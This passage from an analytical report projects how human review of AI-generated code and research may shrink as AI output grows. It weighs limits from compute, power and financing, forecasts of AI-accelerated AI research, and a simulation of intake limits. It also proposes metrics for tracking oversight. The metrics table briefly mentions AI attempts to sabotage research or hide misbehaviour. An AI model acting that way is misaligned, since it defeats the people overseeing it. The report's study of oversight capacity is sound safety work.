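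If the company's output grew 2.5-fold a year and nothing else in the base case changed, substantive coverage in 2030 would still be only 2.1%, up from 1.3%. Coverage would stop falling only if output grew no faster than 1.4-fold a year, which is far below any of these estimates.

The worldwide supply of computing power also isn't a firm limit for a single company, which can outbid others for its share. Sevilla finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. If so, prices may rise or providers may ration access, and companies will have to reserve agents for their most valuable work. Developers at the company in the study had no token limits, so firms with tighter budgets could see slower growth. But the code changes that people review may use only a small part of a company's tokens, and the company could cut back elsewhere.

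Electricity is another constraint. Horton (2026), in *AI is going to run out of power*, cites a projection that AI data centres in the United States will use 50 gigawatts in 2030, up from 5 in 2025, which is growth of about 1.6-fold a year. For computing capacity to grow 2.5-fold a year with that much power, the work chips do per watt would also have to grow about 1.6-fold a year. At the same pace, the data centres would need 500 gigawatts by 2035, which Horton says is more electricity than all American customers now buy. Power therefore looks like a more serious limit after 2030 than before, unless construction falls behind.

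Construction has already run into delays. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of 2030 spending on AI chips, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion*. One reason was a delay to 5.8 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity, more than the 5 gigawatts AI data centres used in 2025. The others were tighter financing and slower growth in the recurring revenue AI developers add.

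In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson argues from Anthropic's construction plans that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. This is compatible with the SemiAnalysis forecast, because a developer may have enough money for its next few data centres but not for those it wants in 2030.

Growth in AI output may also slow once most pull requests are AI-written. The company in the study labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written by April 2026, so further growth has to come from more pull requests per developer or from more developers. He and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raised developers' output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by about 12% in older ones, though the 12% is too small to distinguish from no effect. Output may therefore grow much more slowly at a bank or an insurer with decades of old code.

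The gain at this company also grew as developers gained experience, from about 12% when they first adopted AI to about double after nine months. The data end too early to show where the gain levels off. If output per reviewer doubled twice more and then stopped growing, substantive coverage would settle at about 5%, which is four times the base-case value for 2030 but a quarter of the April 2026 level.

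### What could speed it up?

AI systems that do AI research could increase the growth rate. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose evaluators had extensive access to the company. They estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice the historical rate, though they wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. They guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

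Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They belong to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members had expected a much smaller speedup. Even in their most aggressive model, from less than three months earlier, the probability of a speedup this large by November 2026 was below 4%.

All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. They define this roughly as the point when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

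Their estimates of when the AI researcher will arrive range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Extending a trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending staff estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7-fold acceleration, gives a median of February 2027.

The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than agreement between independent forecasts would be, because they draw on overlapping evidence about recent progress, much of it from Anthropic. Researchers at METR and Anthropic are significantly uncertain about how to interpret that evidence. Still, the methods would have to be badly wrong for AI research to have no effect on growth before 2030.

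Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar view from the same assessment. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for dramatic acceleration at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. She calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

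Progress had sped up before this, for other reasons. Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as in the two years before. It notes that the change roughly coincided with the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, and with more use of reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. Extending the earlier trend would have given too low a projection, even if AI systems had contributed nothing to the research.

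None of these figures measures the number of outputs. As an illustration, if output growth sped up in line with AI progress, it would rise from 2.8-fold a year to 2.8^1.7, or about 5.8-fold. With the number of reviewers still growing 1.4-fold a year, the net growth factor would be 4.1, close to the fastest path in the projections above.

This probably overstates the effect, because the company's growth up to April 2026 already includes some of the acceleration, and part of that growth came from developers learning to use the tools. Growth of 5.8-fold would also exceed Li's estimate for agent capacity. If output grew 4.6-fold instead, substantive coverage in 2030 would be about 0.2%, compared with 0.1% at a net growth factor of 4.

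Automated research could also change review capacity. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could free researchers from routine work and give them more time for oversight. If developers who now review for eight hours a week did so for 40, capacity would rise fivefold, enough to offset about 2.3 years of growth if output doubles every year. But companies might employ fewer researchers or have them work on making AI more capable. A company with superhuman AI researchers would have little commercial reason to keep human ones, so its capacity for human review could shrink as its output surged.

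Lifland and colleagues urge companies to pause or pace frontier development. A pause would remove much of the possible acceleration, but output could still grow because companies could keep finding new uses for existing models.

### How much time would limits on intake buy?

For institutions that accept work from the public, Naito simulated three policies over 30 years. The first relies on strengthening supervision, mainly by hiring reviewers. The second adds a limit on submissions per person, which in the simulation lets total volume at most double. The third also adds his cost score, which makes people wait longer to submit unusually heavy work. He ran the simulation 100,000 times, drawing the inputs at random from these ranges:

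| Input | Assumed range |
|---|---|
| Share of capacity in use at the start | 10–50% |
| Growth of volume | 10–27% a year |
| Growth of load per item | 10–40% a year |
| Capacity added each year, with hiring alone | 10–20% of the original |
| Capacity added each year, with the limit | 5–13% of the original |
| Capacity added each year, with the limit and the score | 2–8% of the original |
| Share of load that the score removes at first | 50–95% |
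| Time until the score stops working | 5–50 years |

The lower figures for capacity reflect an assumption that running the controls uses money and staff that could otherwise strengthen review.

In the median run, demand first exceeded capacity in year 5 with hiring alone and in year 8 with both controls. The median delay from using both controls instead of hiring alone was three years, and in half of the runs it was between one and four years. Using both controls kept demand within capacity for longer than hiring alone in 91% of runs, but that percentage depends on the assumed ranges and isn't evidence that the policy works.

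The gain depends heavily on the score. With the limit but no score, and the same slow growth in capacity, the policy outlasted hiring in only 16% of runs, while hiring lasted longer in 55%. If the score stops working within about six years, the combined policy outlasts hiring in fewer than half of the runs, however strong the score was at first. If the score initially removes half of the load, it must keep working for about ten years for the policy to outlast hiring in most runs. Naito suggests that applicants might learn to get around the score within one or two years, which is well outside the range in his main simulation.

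Growth in load per item matters almost as much as how long the score lasts. With no growth in load, the median gain is at least 16 years. This follows from the inputs, since an institution that starts with at most half its capacity in use can't run out if volume at most doubles. If load grows 10–40% a year because people submit longer and denser work, the limit loses much of its value. Naito says there is no direct evidence for this range.

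His range for volume may be too low in some fields. He notes that mathematics submissions to arXiv from January to August 2026 were 33.5% above the same period in 2025. Not all of these papers go to journals, but the increase is already above his upper limit of 27%.

When volume grows 50–100% a year, hiring alone fails within two years in the median run, while the combined policy lasts eight. The limit is also more useful by itself in such fields. If it takes no resources from hiring, it beats hiring alone in about 80% of runs, with a median gain of three years. A fast-growing journal therefore has good reason to try a simple limit first and add a score only if submissions get heavier.

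These results can't be applied to the software company because it started the projection with coverage already below 100%, whereas Naito's institutions start with between two and ten times the capacity they need. Even these institutions have to ration review. In year 10 of the median run, an institution relying on hiring could review only 18% of demand, and one with both controls could review half of the load that still arrives.

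### Which data would narrow the range?

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking how far AI companies automate their own research and what happens to oversight. Six would directly help replace assumptions about review with measurements.

| Metric | What companies would record | What it would help to estimate | Feasibility, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher time allocation | Hours spent on review and other activities | Review capacity | Moderate |
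| Oversight retrospectives | Who reviewed a sample of outputs, how, and which defects appeared | Coverage and missed errors | Low to moderate |
| AI permission lists | Actions that AI may take with or without human approval | Share of output that needs review | Moderate to high |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI contributed, and what oversight people exercised | Where careful review matters most | Low to moderate |
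| Oversight red-teaming | Share of staged sabotage attempts that oversight catches | How well review works | Low to moderate |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research or hide misbehaviour | How much review is necessary | Low to moderate |

Time tracking and company records of reviewed outputs would be especially useful together. If they showed that people had spent 1,000 hours reviewing 2,000 outputs in a week, the average load, L, would be 30 minutes per output. Repeating the calculation each quarter would show whether L was rising or falling. The company would also have to record the size and type of each output, since the average could fall just because reviewers had chosen easier items.

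Permission lists would help show whether a fall in human review was company policy or a sign of overload, but formal rules may differ from practice, and reviewers may approve work without properly reviewing it. Retrospectives would reveal more but are the hardest to produce, because companies would need to track which parts of an output AI had written, agree on what counts as a defect, and wait for defects to surface.

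Companies already publish some of the other metrics. Chan and colleagues note that AI developers commonly report benchmark results, and that several publish tests for misaligned behaviour in the documents that accompany new models. The document for Claude Opus 4.5 also included results from a staff survey. Anthropic has since published staff estimates of their productivity and a graph, described by Lifland and colleagues, of the share of its research and development that AI has automated. These figures mostly help estimate how fast output might grow. For the six metrics in the table, the March 2026 paper cites no regular company figures. It describes surveys, software or tracking systems that companies still had to develop.

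Some of the missing data would be commercially sensitive. METR could publish its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. Outsiders therefore can't fully check the estimate that prompted the AI Futures Project to shorten its forecasts.

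A review rate reveals much less about how to build a model, but the paper still rates retrospectives as moderately to highly sensitive because they could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns. Companies might be more willing to share such figures with auditors, or with a government that published only industry totals. Totals would hide differences between companies, though, and someone would still have to check that all the companies counted reviews the same way.

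One more year of records from the company in He and colleagues' study would narrow the projections considerably. Net growth factors of 1.3, 2 and 4 lead to substantive coverage of 16%, 11% and 5% respectively by April 2027. The company handles tens of thousands of pull requests a year, so chance variation would be too small to hide those differences. Explaining the result would also require records of review time and exemptions.
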